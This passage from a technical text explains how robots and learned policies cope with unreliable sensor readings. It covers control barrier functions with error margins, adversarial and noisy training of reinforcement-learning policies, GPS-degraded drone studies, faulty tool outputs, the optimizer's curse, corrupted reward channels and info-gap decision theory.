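They trace the problem partly to the size of the ball, which lets the weight shift to any set of errors. If the weight can shift only between whole groups, robust training can select a different network from ordinary training. Suppose 80% of the images are taken in daylight and 20% at night. Network A is wrong 10% of the time in both, while network B is wrong 5% of the time in daylight and 25% at night. Ordinary training selects B, because its average error is 9%, compared with 10% for A. If the share of night images could be anything, the worst-case error is 10% for A and 25% for B, so group-robust training selects A.

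Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 that training of this kind raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in two image tasks and one language task. They found that it needed strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data, because a large network can otherwise get every training example right, leaving no loss in any group to give more weight to.

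Those gains came in tasks where the designer knew the groups in advance and the test contained the same groups. Results for new conditions have been much less encouraging. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared plain training with methods for handling new kinds of images, including a group-robust one, on seven datasets. When they tuned every method equally carefully, none beat plain training by more than about one percentage point on average. A year later, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found much the same on most of the real-world shifts in their WILDS benchmark.

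Later work explains part of the gain from group-robust training. Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2022) often matched it just by giving each group an equal number of training examples. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found in the same year that retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on a small balanced set could be enough, which suggests that the rest of the network had already learned the necessary features.

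Roschewitz and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although they tested losses designed for calibration rather than robustness. After recalibration, no special loss consistently beat the standard one, whereas starting from a foundation model helped throughout. But more specialised pretraining isn't always better. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, encoders trained on satellite images were no more accurate under shift than those trained on everyday photographs, and they became more overconfident.

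A designer who knows which conditions matter should probably collect more images of them and balance the groups before trying anything more elaborate. Robust training may still be worth testing when some groups are rare and errors on them are serious. Neither approach bounds the network's error, so the designer still has to measure how wrong the network can be.

### Using an error bound in control

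A bound on perception error is useful only if the controller leaves room for it. One way to do this is a *control barrier function*, which keeps a system inside a safe region. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is positive or zero in the safe region and negative outside it, then allows only controls *u* that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of κ*h*.) Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. On the boundary, where *h* is zero, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there.

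Suppose the robot must stay at least 2 m from an obstacle at distance *x*, so *h* = *x* − 2. If it drives towards the obstacle at speed *u*, *h* falls at the rate *u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ κ(*x* − 2). With κ = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 6 m away, up to 1 m/s at 4 m, and not at all at 2 m. A *safety filter* applies this limit to the planner's commands. It leaves safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest command that meets the condition.

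The guarantee assumes that the robot knows *x*. If the network's estimate is 6 m but could be too high by 1 m, the true distance may be 5 m, where the highest safe speed is 1.5 m/s. Dean and colleagues' *measurement-robust control barrier function* adds a margin for such errors. For a system whose rate of change is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the filter must find a control that satisfies

$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u - \varepsilon\big(c_f + c_h + c_g\lVert u \rVert\big) \ge -\kappa h(\hat{x})$$

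The first two terms are the rate of change of *h* at the estimated state *x̂*, split into the part that occurs without control and the part the control causes. The margin is proportional to ε, the bound on the estimation error. The constants *c_f*, *c_h* and *c_g* are limits on how fast *L_f h*, κ*h* and *L_g h* can change with the state.

For the robot, *c_f* and *c_g* are zero and *c_h* is 0.5, so the condition reduces to *u* ≤ 0.5(*x̂* − 2 − ε). With an estimate of 6 m and a bound of 1 m, the limit is 1.5 m/s, the same as the worst-case answer. The *c_g* term matters when the effect of a command depends on the robot's position, for example, because the ground gets steeper. If *c_g* is 0.1, the limit falls to about 1.36 m/s because larger commands add more uncertainty.

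A larger error bound leaves fewer permissible commands, and may leave none. At an estimated 2.5 m with a bound of 1 m, the condition requires the robot to reverse, which it may be unable to do. Designers often let the filter break the condition at a heavy penalty so that it always returns some command, but the guarantee then no longer strictly holds. Dean and colleagues also use the condition to calculate the largest error the filter can tolerate in each state, which shows where the network needs more training data. With the constants from the start of this section, the network needs 25 nearby images for a state where the filter can tolerate an error of just over 0.3 m, and 100 for one where it can tolerate just over 0.2 m.

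In a simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance, an ordinary filter let the machine leave its safe region when the measured tilt had a constant error of 0.2, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and tilt. The largest error under the robust filter was then 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the filter tolerated a small violation. These are single simulated runs from one starting point, and none tested a large violation. Enforcing a barrier condition may also achieve little if the condition suits the task badly. For example, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) reports that filtering a trained policy's actions this way brought negligible improvement in simulated drone traffic.

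The crossing robot can hit an obstacle if its error bound fails. With ε = 1, it stops when its estimate is 3 m. If the network constantly overestimates the distance by 1 m, the robot stops at 2 m, as intended. If the error is 1.5 m, it stops at 1.5 m, and if the error is 3 m, it doesn't stop before touching the obstacle. The robot can hit a glass door at speed. If the network measures the distance to a wall 10 m behind the glass, the filter permits 3.5 m/s at impact. The estimated distance satisfies the filter's condition throughout, so the filter can't detect the failure.

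At the Segway camera's 15 images a second, a conformal bound with 90% coverage fails about three times every two seconds. One bad image may do little harm, because a robot at 2 m/s moves only 13 cm before the next image. Failures that persist, as they would in fog, are more dangerous, but the 90% figure doesn't distinguish them from isolated ones.

To be 99% sure that no image fails during a one-minute trip of 900 images, the designer could limit the failure rate to one in 90,000 per image, which would take at least 89,999 calibration errors. Calibrating on whole trips is usually better. If engineers record the largest error in each of 99 trips, the largest of these has a 99% chance of covering the entire next trip, provided that trip resembles the others. This bound can still fail once the filter starts to use it, because the robot will then drive more slowly, keep further away and see different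 images. The engineers should therefore repeat some of the trips with the filter switched on and check that the bound still holds.

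## Training and protecting learned policies that act on unreliable observations

A bound on perception error limits how wrong an observation can be, but how a robot responds to a wrong observation depends on its policy. Many policies are now neural networks trained in simulation by *reinforcement learning*, a trial-and-error method that assigns a reward after each step and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. If the simulated sensors are perfect, this training does not teach the policy to allow for sensor error.

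A learned policy can fail because of tiny errors in its observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that won every point in the video game Pong. It lost every point when they altered each pixel by at most 1/255 of its brightness range, choosing the changes to do the most harm.

### The state-adversarial decision process

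Zhang and colleagues' model of this problem starts from an ordinary decision process in which the system sees the true state *s*. It adds an adversary, and each step then runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks a false state *ŝ* from a permitted set *B*(*s*).
2. The policy sees *ŝ* and chooses an action.
3. The world moves on from the true state *s*, with its usual probabilities and rewards.

The set *B*(*s*) usually contains every state within a fixed distance of the true one. For example, if a rangefinder can be wrong by up to 1 m, *B*(*s*) contains every distance within 1 m of the true distance. The designer needs to know only a limit on the error, not how likely each error is.

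This is more pessimistic than a robust POMDP in which nature chooses a miss rate between 0.05 and 0.30 and each reading is then drawn at random at that rate. Here the adversary chooses each reading directly, so a detector that can be wrong will be wrong whenever an error would do the most damage.

Suppose a robot faces two doors, one of them open, and an adversary can make either door look like the open one. The robot receives a reward of 1 for going to the open door and 0 otherwise.

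| Policy | Reward if the left door is open | Reward if the right door is open |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the door that looks open | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Following the sensor is the worst policy, and tossing a coin is better in both states. No policy is best in both states, so the problem has no optimal policy in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that a random policy can be better than any deterministic policy, and that an optimal policy may not exist. A designer can still assign probabilities to the starting states and compare policies by their average reward, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

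### Penalising sensitivity to small errors

If false observations hardly change a policy's actions, they can't do much harm. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward that an adversary can take away:

$$\text{largest loss} \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} TV\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The total variation distance *TV* measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true state and the false one. The constant α depends on the largest reward and the discount factor γ. Andam and colleagues correct the original α to 2*r*/(1 − γ)², where *r* is the size of the largest reward. They also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states the policy visits.

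At γ = 0.99 the correction is small, raising the coefficient from 19,802*r* to 20,000*r*. The total discounted rewards of any two policies differ by at most 200*r*, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below 0.01. The bound is a reason to reduce sensitivity, but it is rarely a useful guarantee.

In training, the designer adds a penalty to the usual objective. For a robot that chooses its speed, the penalty at each state is

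$$\frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left(\frac{v(\hat{s}) - v(s)}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where *v* is the policy's average speed and σ is the spread of speeds it tries. Suppose the policy drives at 1.5 m/s when the obstacle is 5 m away, but a 1 m error could change that to 1 or 2 m/s. With σ = 0.5 m/s, the penalty is 0.5. A flatter policy that stays between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s has a penalty of 0.08. To find the worst *ŝ*, the software can search by gradient or calculate limits on the network's output over the whole set. Those limits can also certify that no error within the set changes the action by more than a stated amount.

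The designer must also choose the penalty's weight, usually by trying several fixed values. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on worst-case performance, then raise the weight during training when the policy violates the limit and lower it when the policy meets it.

A policy can have low sensitivity to its observations and still behave badly. For example, a robot that always brakes incurs no sensitivity penalty. At a crossing, the robot should act differently when the path is "blocked" than when it is "clear", so a heavy penalty discourages it from using its detector.

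The table gives the rewards that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 for three simulated walking tasks. These results are now of historical interest, but they show how much the reward depends on the kind of error.

| Task | Ordinary policy, no error | Ordinary, random error | Ordinary, strongest attack | Penalised, no error | Penalised, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
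| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The random errors had the same size limit as the attacks but did little harm, probably because they partly cancel out from one step to the next. If a sensor's noise is independent at each step, preparing for an adversary may be unnecessary. Spoofed GPS signals and errors that persist in one direction are more dangerous.

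### Training against an adversary

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacking a policy during training so that it would adapt usually failed. When they attacked the Hopper policy on half of the training steps, its reward fell to 174 even without an attack.

*Alternating training*, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), uses a second network as the adversary. The adversary learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which false observations reduce the policy's reward most, while the policy stays fixed. Then the adversary stays fixed while the policy learns to act well despite the false observations, and the two phases repeat.

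Training a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations requires extra simulation to train the adversary, which must choose a false value for every part of the observation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient variant in which the adversary chooses a target action for the policy. The method then uses gradients to search for a false observation that pushes the policy towards that action. In both cases, the policy is trained only against the attacks its adversary found.

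### Worst-case values and beliefs

A different method, called WocaR, estimates how well each action would turn out under attack:

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q_{\text{worst}}(s', a') \Big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the next state, and 𝒜(*s*′) contains every action that a permitted false observation could cause there. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value. Suppose a robot can take a narrow path beside a canal or a slightly longer, wider path. A 1 m error could put the robot in the water on the canal path but would be harmless on the wider one, so the canal path has a low worst-case value. A sensitivity penalty alone wouldn't distinguish the two paths, because it measures changes in the action and not their consequences.

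*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives more recent scores for WocaR. On one simulated task, WocaR scored 3,629 without errors, 3,637 with random errors and 1,171 under the strongest of six attacks, a loss of 68%. Under the other attacks it scored between 1,452 and 3,657, so testing only one attack could have been very misleading. Andam and colleagues derive a bound that contains both the worst-case value and the sensitivity penalty, which helps explain why combining them has worked better in practice.

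These methods treat each observation separately, although earlier observations can rule out some of the possible states. A set-membership filter removes those states, and the robot can then choose the action with the best worst-case outcome over the remaining ones.

In 2024, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng published a learned method that uses the history of observations to infer which states are plausible, then plans for the worst of them. This is less cautious than planning for every state within the error limit, but it can exclude the true state if the inference is wrong.

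### Random noise and a memory

Designers can also train a policy on many random sensor errors rather than adversarial ones. The policy needs memory to benefit fully from this training. If the simulator draws a rangefinder offset once at the start of each run, a recurrent network can learn to estimate the offset from early readings and correct for it later. A network without memory can only learn one compromise policy for all offsets. If the simulator instead draws a new error at every step, memory helps by letting the network average readings.

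In work published in 2018, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block with a robot hand, then ran it on a physical hand. The training used both fixed and varying noise. A designer who is unsure which kind a sensor has should include both.

Training a policy in a simulator with sensor noise is a form of Bayesian averaging, because the simulator's noise distribution acts as a prior. The policy learns to do well on average over the simulated errors, so rare errors have little influence on it. If the rangefinder reads 3 m too long in 1% of runs, a policy that crashes in all of those runs may still have an excellent average score.

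### How far robust training generalises

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust methods under 273 disturbances, including errors in observations, actions and physical dynamics. The robust methods did better on average than standard ones, but both got much worse as disturbances grew stronger. A method's intended use was also a poor guide to its strengths. A designer therefore can't assume that a method built for observation errors will be the best choice for a faulty sensor, and should compare several on the actual task.

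Many of the standard tests also give every part of the observation the same error limit after rescaling, but a robot's sensors may measure its heading accurately and its position poorly. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) tests an ordinary policy and three robust ones with limits that differ between parts. These limits are closer to the ranges a designer would get from testing each sensor separately.

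### Drones trained with contaminated GPS

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to delivery drones, which broadcast their GPS positions so that others can avoid them. If GPS is unreliable across an area, a drone may have the wrong position for itself and for every other drone nearby.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, March 2026) simulates drones on fixed routes that cross and merge. All the drones use the same policy. Once a second, each one can speed up or slow down by 2.57 m/s, or hold its speed. Two drones that come within 100 m of each other count as a near-collision.

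They use a form of the contamination model. With probability *R*, a drone's whole observation is false, and otherwise it is exact. A false observation can be wrong by up to 60 m in each position coordinate, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. To find a harmful one, the software calculates how the policy's expected reward changes with each part of the observation, then moves every part by its full limit in the direction that lowers the reward:

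$$\hat{s} = s - \kappa \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla V(s)\big)$$

Here κ contains the error limits and *V* is the expected reward. Evaluating the formula takes a single gradient calculation, instead of the long search or second network that other adversarial methods need. The formula is exact if *V* is linear within the limits. If *V* curves smoothly, the approximation error grows with the square of the limits.

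The researchers first train a policy with perfect observations and freeze a copy of it as a *teacher*. They then train a new policy with *R* at various levels from 0 to 0.5, using the teacher's *V* to create the false observations. One penalty keeps the new policy's actions similar under true and false observations, and another keeps its actions close to the teacher's when the observations are accurate.

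| Share of false observations | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near zero | near zero |
| up to about 0.25 | near zero | near zero |
| up to about 0.35 | rising steeply | near zero |
| 0.95 | about 18 near-collisions per run | about 5 |

Each result is an average over 100 simulated runs. Robust training raised the share of false observations at which the drones still operated nearly safely from about 25% to 35%, with no visible loss of performance when GPS was perfect. Both penalties were necessary. Without the teacher penalty, training became unstable and the drones had many near-collisions even with perfect GPS. With only the teacher penalty, the policy did well when few observations were false but got sharply worse when more than about 50% were.

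Zongo and colleagues decided separately at each step whether an observation would be false, which they identify as an important weakness of their test. A real spoofer may first match the genuine signal and then slowly move the reported position away, so each reading looks plausible. They expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. They also compared the robust policy only with the ordinary one, so the study doesn't show that their adversary works better than simpler methods such as random noise. Their model didn't include delayed or lost broadcasts.

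### Correct the observation or override the action?

Retraining isn't always possible, for instance when a supplier delivers a finished policy. In the July study, Zongo and Wei took a policy trained on perfect GPS and, without retraining it, compared two ways of protecting it while it runs.

In this study *R* is the strength of the degradation, not its probability, so the results aren't comparable with those from March. An observation is a mixture of the true state and a false one:

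$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi$$

where ξ is within 60 m of the truth in each position coordinate and within 2 m/s in speed. The observed position can therefore be wrong by up to 60*R* metres in each coordinate. The drones don't know *R*, so the designer assumes an upper bound for it. The simulated adversary makes other drones look further away and hides the fact that they are approaching.

Both protections begin by working out the most dangerous situation consistent with the observation. With an assumed bound of 0.7, each position could be wrong by 42 m, so the software moves two drones 42 m towards each other. If they appear to be 250 m apart along one axis, it treats them as 166 m apart. It also assumes the highest closing speed within the limits. After that, the two methods differ:

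- **Correcting the observation** gives the policy this worst-case picture, and the drone takes whatever action the policy chooses.
- **Overriding the action** gives the policy the original observation. A control barrier function then checks the chosen action against the worst-case picture and replaces it if it fails.

The table gives near-collisions per run for the unprotected policy and for corrected observations with an assumed bound of 0.7.

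| True degradation *R* | Unprotected | Corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report that correction cut the average from 0.24 to 0.02, about 90%. (These averages presumably cover all 21 levels they tested, since they don't match the averages of the six rows.) The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. With a perfect signal, however, correction made near-collisions four times as frequent, perhaps because a drone that slows down for an imaginary conflict can get in another drone's way.

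The assumed bound matters a great deal. A bound of 0.1 was too small, and near-collisions stayed close to the unprotected rate once the true degradation reached 0.25. A bound of 1.0 was too large and caused false alarms when the signal was good. A bound of about 0.7 worked best, and it still worked fairly well when the true degradation exceeded it.

Overriding the drones' actions barely helped. With assumed bounds up to 0.7, the filter changed relatively few actions. With a bound of 1.0, it overrode nearly every decision when degradation was low, but the drones were no safer. A permitted action was almost always available, so a lack of options doesn't explain this result.

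Zongo and Wei attribute this result to the different time horizons of the filter and the policy. The barrier function checks separation and closing speed one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. Overriding the policy can interrupt such a sequence, but correcting its observation leaves the sequence intact and starts it earlier. The sensitivity tests support this explanation. When the researchers gave closing speed a large weight in the barrier function, overriding the policy worked worse than no protection, whereas correcting the observation worked about equally well at every weight they tried.

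They don't conclude that overrides are useless in general. Their barrier function was designed by hand and added after training, and the drones had only three actions. A barrier learned together with the policy might do better. An override can also provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, which a regulator may require. Correction can't provide this guarantee because it relies on the policy responding sensibly to a worst-case input that may never have appeared in training.

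The test also favours correction because the adversary always made traffic look safer than it was, and the correction shifts observations in exactly the opposite direction. Ordinary GPS errors will sometimes make another drone look too close, and the correction would then add to the error. The study assumes accurate headings and doesn't measure how much time the extra caution adds. Zongo and Wei suggest combining correction with a policy trained on false observations but haven't yet tested the combination.

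### Sensor corruption in the middle of a task

Sensors can also fail after a robot has begun to act. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this for simulated robot arms that pick up and move objects. The benchmark runs each of its 8,000 cases twice, with the same actions up to a chosen moment. At that moment, the scene or the camera images change in one run but not in the other. Any difference in success therefore comes from the change and what follows.

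All 14 policies performed worse after a change in conditions, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the objects and disturbing the cameras usually lowered performance the most. In the sensor-noise cases, the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% without the noise to 0.3% with it.

The researchers then tried repairing the images before they reached a policy called X-VLA, in 300 cases where noise and black patches appeared partway through the task. The repair software fills in the patches from their surroundings and smooths the noise. One version repairs every image, and a *gated* version repairs only images whose estimated noise or black area exceeds a threshold. It receives no signal that a fault has occurred and no clean image for comparison.

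| Processing | Success with no new corruption | Success with corruption mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Repair every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Gated repair | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Gated repair raised success after corruption by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.3. It fixed 33 cases that had failed without repair but caused failures in 12 that had succeeded. It recovered about a quarter of the success lost to corruption, leaving a gap of 19.3 points. The difference between gated and constant repair was too small to show that either raises success more, though the gate left nearly all images unchanged when there was no new corruption.

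This experiment was an easy test of the gate, because its noise threshold was 12 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and the added noise had a standard deviation of 24 or 36. The gate activated on every new image the policy received after the corruption began. Noise near the threshold, or a fault such as blur that the software wasn't built to repair, would be a harder test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured whether the arm completed its task, but not whether it hit anything on the way.

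Many of these policies choose several actions at once and carry them out before using another image, so a robot may act on outdated information for a while. Using new images more often didn't solve the wider problem, because a new image is of limited help if the policy can't interpret it. In tests that varied the number of actions between images for four policies, success remained 11 to 23 points lower after a change at every setting.

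### Faulty results from software tools

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by writing text and calling software, has a similar problem when a calculator, database or search engine returns a wrong result. A wrong number is harder to notice than an error message because it may look just like a right one. In 2024, Jimin Sun and colleagues studied such silent errors in *Tools Fail*, partly by giving language models a broken calculator. The models often accepted its wrong answers, but they caught more of them when warned that the tool might be unreliable. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often current agents fail.

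The agent's best response depends on the tool's error rate. Suppose an agent's own estimate is right 90% of the time, the tool is right between 80% and 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, there is a 31% to 92% chance that it is the tool, so the agent can't resolve disagreements by always trusting the tool or always trusting itself. Calling the same tool again may only repeat the error, much as processing one camera frame twice does, so a check from a different source is more useful.

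### Choosing the option with the luckiest error

Even unbiased measurements become misleading when a system uses them to pick the best of many options. Suppose a planner scores 100 routes that are in fact equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The route with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is known only to be between 1 and 3 points, the planner overrates its chosen route by about 2.5 to 7.5 points on average.

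James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It grows slowly with the number of options, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 options to 3.2 for 1,000. It also affects error ranges. If each route's range contains its true value 90% of the time, the chosen route's range does so less than 1% of the time.

Real options usually differ in quality. Suppose the routes' true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2.

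| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the chosen route | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

Noisier measurements raise the winning score but lead to a worse choice of route. If half the options have an error of 1 and the other half have an error of 3, a planner that compares raw scores will also pick mostly from the noisier half.

Bayes' rule corrects for this by moving each score towards the average. In this example, it multiplies the score by 0.8 if the error is 1 and by 0.31 if the error is 3. A designer who knows only the range can apply both factors and see whether the choice changes. A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen route again, because the new measurement's error didn't influence the choice. This won't help if the same error recurs, as it would with a miscalibrated camera.

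Reinforcement learning algorithms can also be misled by noise in their own value estimates. Many estimate the value of a state by taking the highest of several noisy action values, which makes the estimate too high on average. Hado van Hasselt's *double Q-learning*, published in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't carry over into the value.

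### When the reward itself comes through a faulty sensor

Selection is most harmful when the faulty measurement is the reward. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues analysed this case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent is meant to earn a high true reward but observes only a reported reward, which may be wrong in some states.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave parcels at 1,000 places and gets its reward from a switch at each one that registers deliveries. At ten places the switch is stuck and reports the maximum reward whether or not a parcel arrives. A robot that searches for the highest reported reward will tend to settle on one of these ten, even if nobody has tampered with the switches. More experience strengthens its preference for that place, because the stuck switch reports the maximum reward every time.

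Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no agent can do well under every possible corruption, because a place with a truly high reward and a place with a stuck switch can produce identical data. They propose two remedies. The agent can get information about a place from several sources, such as a customer's report as well as the switch. Or it can choose at random among the places with good reported rewards instead of always taking the best, which is called *quantilisation*. At most ten of the robot's 100 highest-scoring places have stuck switches, so if it picks among those 100 at random, the chance of a worthless delivery is at most 10%. Quantilisation gives a lower reward than the best place with a working switch would, and it works only if good places far outnumber faulty ones.

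The simulator in the March drone study calculated rewards from the drones' true positions, even when their observations were false. A drone that kept learning in real traffic, however, would have to use GPS to judge its distance from other aircraft. If the GPS made a near-collision look like a safe pass, the drone would be rewarded for it and become more likely to fly the same way again.

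## Testing a policy against sensor error and detecting a wrong range

Most of the methods so far start from a range of sensor error and look for a policy that copes with it. A designer who already has a policy, perhaps from a supplier, can instead work out how large the error can get before the policy performs unacceptably, then check whether the test results fall within that limit. This doesn't require anyone to agree on a range first.

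If the crossing robot crosses after "clear" and waits after "blocked", its average loss per arrival is 19*m* + 1.4, where *m* is the miss rate. If the operator will accept an average loss of up to 4, this policy is acceptable at any miss rate up to 2.6/19, or 0.137. The designer's range runs to 0.30, so the policy fails. It would fail even with the interval from the larger test, which had 120 misses in 1,000 trials, because the upper limit of that interval is about 0.14.

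When the false-alarm rate *f* can vary too, the average loss is 19*m* + 4*f* + 1. A rise in the miss rate *m* increases the loss nearly five times as much as an equal rise in the false-alarm rate, so the engineers should spend most of their testing time on misses. Starting from a miss rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the policy remains acceptable if the miss rate alone rises by up to 0.087, or if both rates rise by up to 0.072 each.

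### Information-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, built a general theory of decision-making around such tolerances. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, teaches it from his 2006 book. The theory needs a best estimate of the unknown quantity, a family of sets *U*(*h*) that spread out from the estimate as *h* grows, and a highest acceptable loss *L*_c. The *robustness* of an action *a* is the largest *h* at which even the worst case is still acceptable:

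$$\hat{h}(a) = \max\Big\{h : \max_{u \in U(h)} L(a,u) \le L_c\Big\}$$

The designer then prefers the action with the greatest robustness. With an estimated miss rate of 0.12 and a loss ceiling of 4, following the detector has a robustness of 0.017, while always waiting doesn't qualify because its loss of 5 exceeds the ceiling. If the ceiling rises to 5, the robustness of following the detector increases to 0.069, but always waiting now meets the ceiling at any miss rate. The choice can thus depend heavily on the ceiling, which is a judgement about acceptable harm.

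Berleant and Anderson (2007), in *Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, use the theory to determine when a robot has too little information to act. If its best option has a 40–90% chance of being right and the mission requires 85%, the robot should gather more information. In their main example, a robot must decide whether it can pull a loaded cart up a slope. It has rough estimates of the load, the gradient and the friction, and the calculated chance of success is anywhere between 0.19 and 1. The range is this wide partly because the calculation assumes nothing about how the force needed and the available grip are related. The robot might therefore check whether the two are independent before it measures anything more precisely.

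Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is a persistent critic of info-gap decision theory. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) argues that the robustness formula is a simple case of Wald's minimax rule and equivalent to the *radius of stability*, a much older measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it stops meeting its conditions. Sniedovich's more serious complaint is that the analysis is local. The model "conducts a Maximin analysis around an estimate" (*Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*), and under severe uncertainty that estimate may be little better than a guess.

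The detector whose outputs might be swapped has this problem. Its accuracy could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and a detour must gain the robot at least 0.2 minutes on average. A designer who estimates the accuracy at 0.9 and applies the theory would have the robot take the detour only after "blocked", which meets the requirement as long as the accuracy is at least 0.65. A designer who estimates it at 0.3 would have the robot take the detour only after "clear". A designer who can't tell whether the outputs are swapped has no good estimate to start from, and a large tolerance around the wrong estimate doesn't help.

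*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who says that the result also depends on how deviations are measured. Suppose detector A has an estimated miss rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, while detector B has 0.01 and 0.30. With a ceiling of 4, A's miss rate can rise by 0.087 and B's by 0.085, so A looks slightly more robust. Relative to the estimates, A's miss rate can grow to 2.7 times and B's to 9.5 times, so B looks far more robust.

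Ben-Haim (2015) addresses both of Sniedovich's charges in a list of frequently asked questions. The usual defence is that the sets *U*(*h*) can grow without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to a neighbourhood chosen in advance. Unlike minimax, this method can be used without specifying how bad things could get, as long as there is a requirement to meet.

Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, since checking any one value of *h* is a minimax calculation. The defenders are right that how much error a policy can tolerate is a different question, and a useful one when nobody can justify a bound. But a large tolerance doesn't show that the error is small. The dispute matters less for most sensors, because engineers can test a detector and get a reasonable estimate of its error, at least for the conditions they tested.

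### Finding the largest tolerable error

The robot's tolerance took one line of algebra because its policy consists of a single decision. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, solve the problem for policies that act over many steps. They start with a finished policy π, a nominal sensor model *O*₀ and the largest acceptable fall in the policy's value, Δ. They then look for the largest deviation δ that the policy can bear:

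$$\delta^* = \max\big\{\delta : V^\pi_{O_0} - V^\pi_{O} \le \Delta \ \text{ for every } O \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } O_0\big\}$$

Here *V* is the policy's expected total reward, and a sensor model is within δ if each of its probabilities differs from the nominal one by at most δ. All the probabilities may change at once, but readings that are impossible under the nominal model stay impossible, so the result doesn't cover a new error code or any other unlisted reading.

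The search is simple because the worst value can never improve as δ grows. Every sensor model within 0.05 of the nominal one is also within 0.10 of it, so whatever harm nature could do at 0.05 it can still do at 0.10. If the policy fails at some δ, it fails at every larger one, and the designer can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval:

1. Test δ = 1. If the policy passes, it tolerates any sensor error of this kind.
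2. Otherwise, test the midpoint between the largest δ known to pass and the smallest known to fail.
3. Replace one end of the interval with the midpoint, and repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

For the crossing robot, with a nominal miss rate of 0.05 and only that rate in doubt, the search fails at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, passes at 0.0625, fails at 0.094 and passes at 0.078 as it converges toward 0.087. Kraske and colleagues stop once the interval has shrunk to one ten-millionth, which takes 24 halvings.

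The hard part of each test is finding the policy's worst value for a given δ. The researchers write the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory nodes. Once the policy is fixed, the world and the controller together form a *Markov chain*, a system that jumps between states with given probabilities. Each state of the chain records the true situation and the controller's current node. The researchers split each jump into a movement and a reading, because otherwise the worst-case calculation could use reading probabilities that don't add up to one.

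### When the error can change between readings

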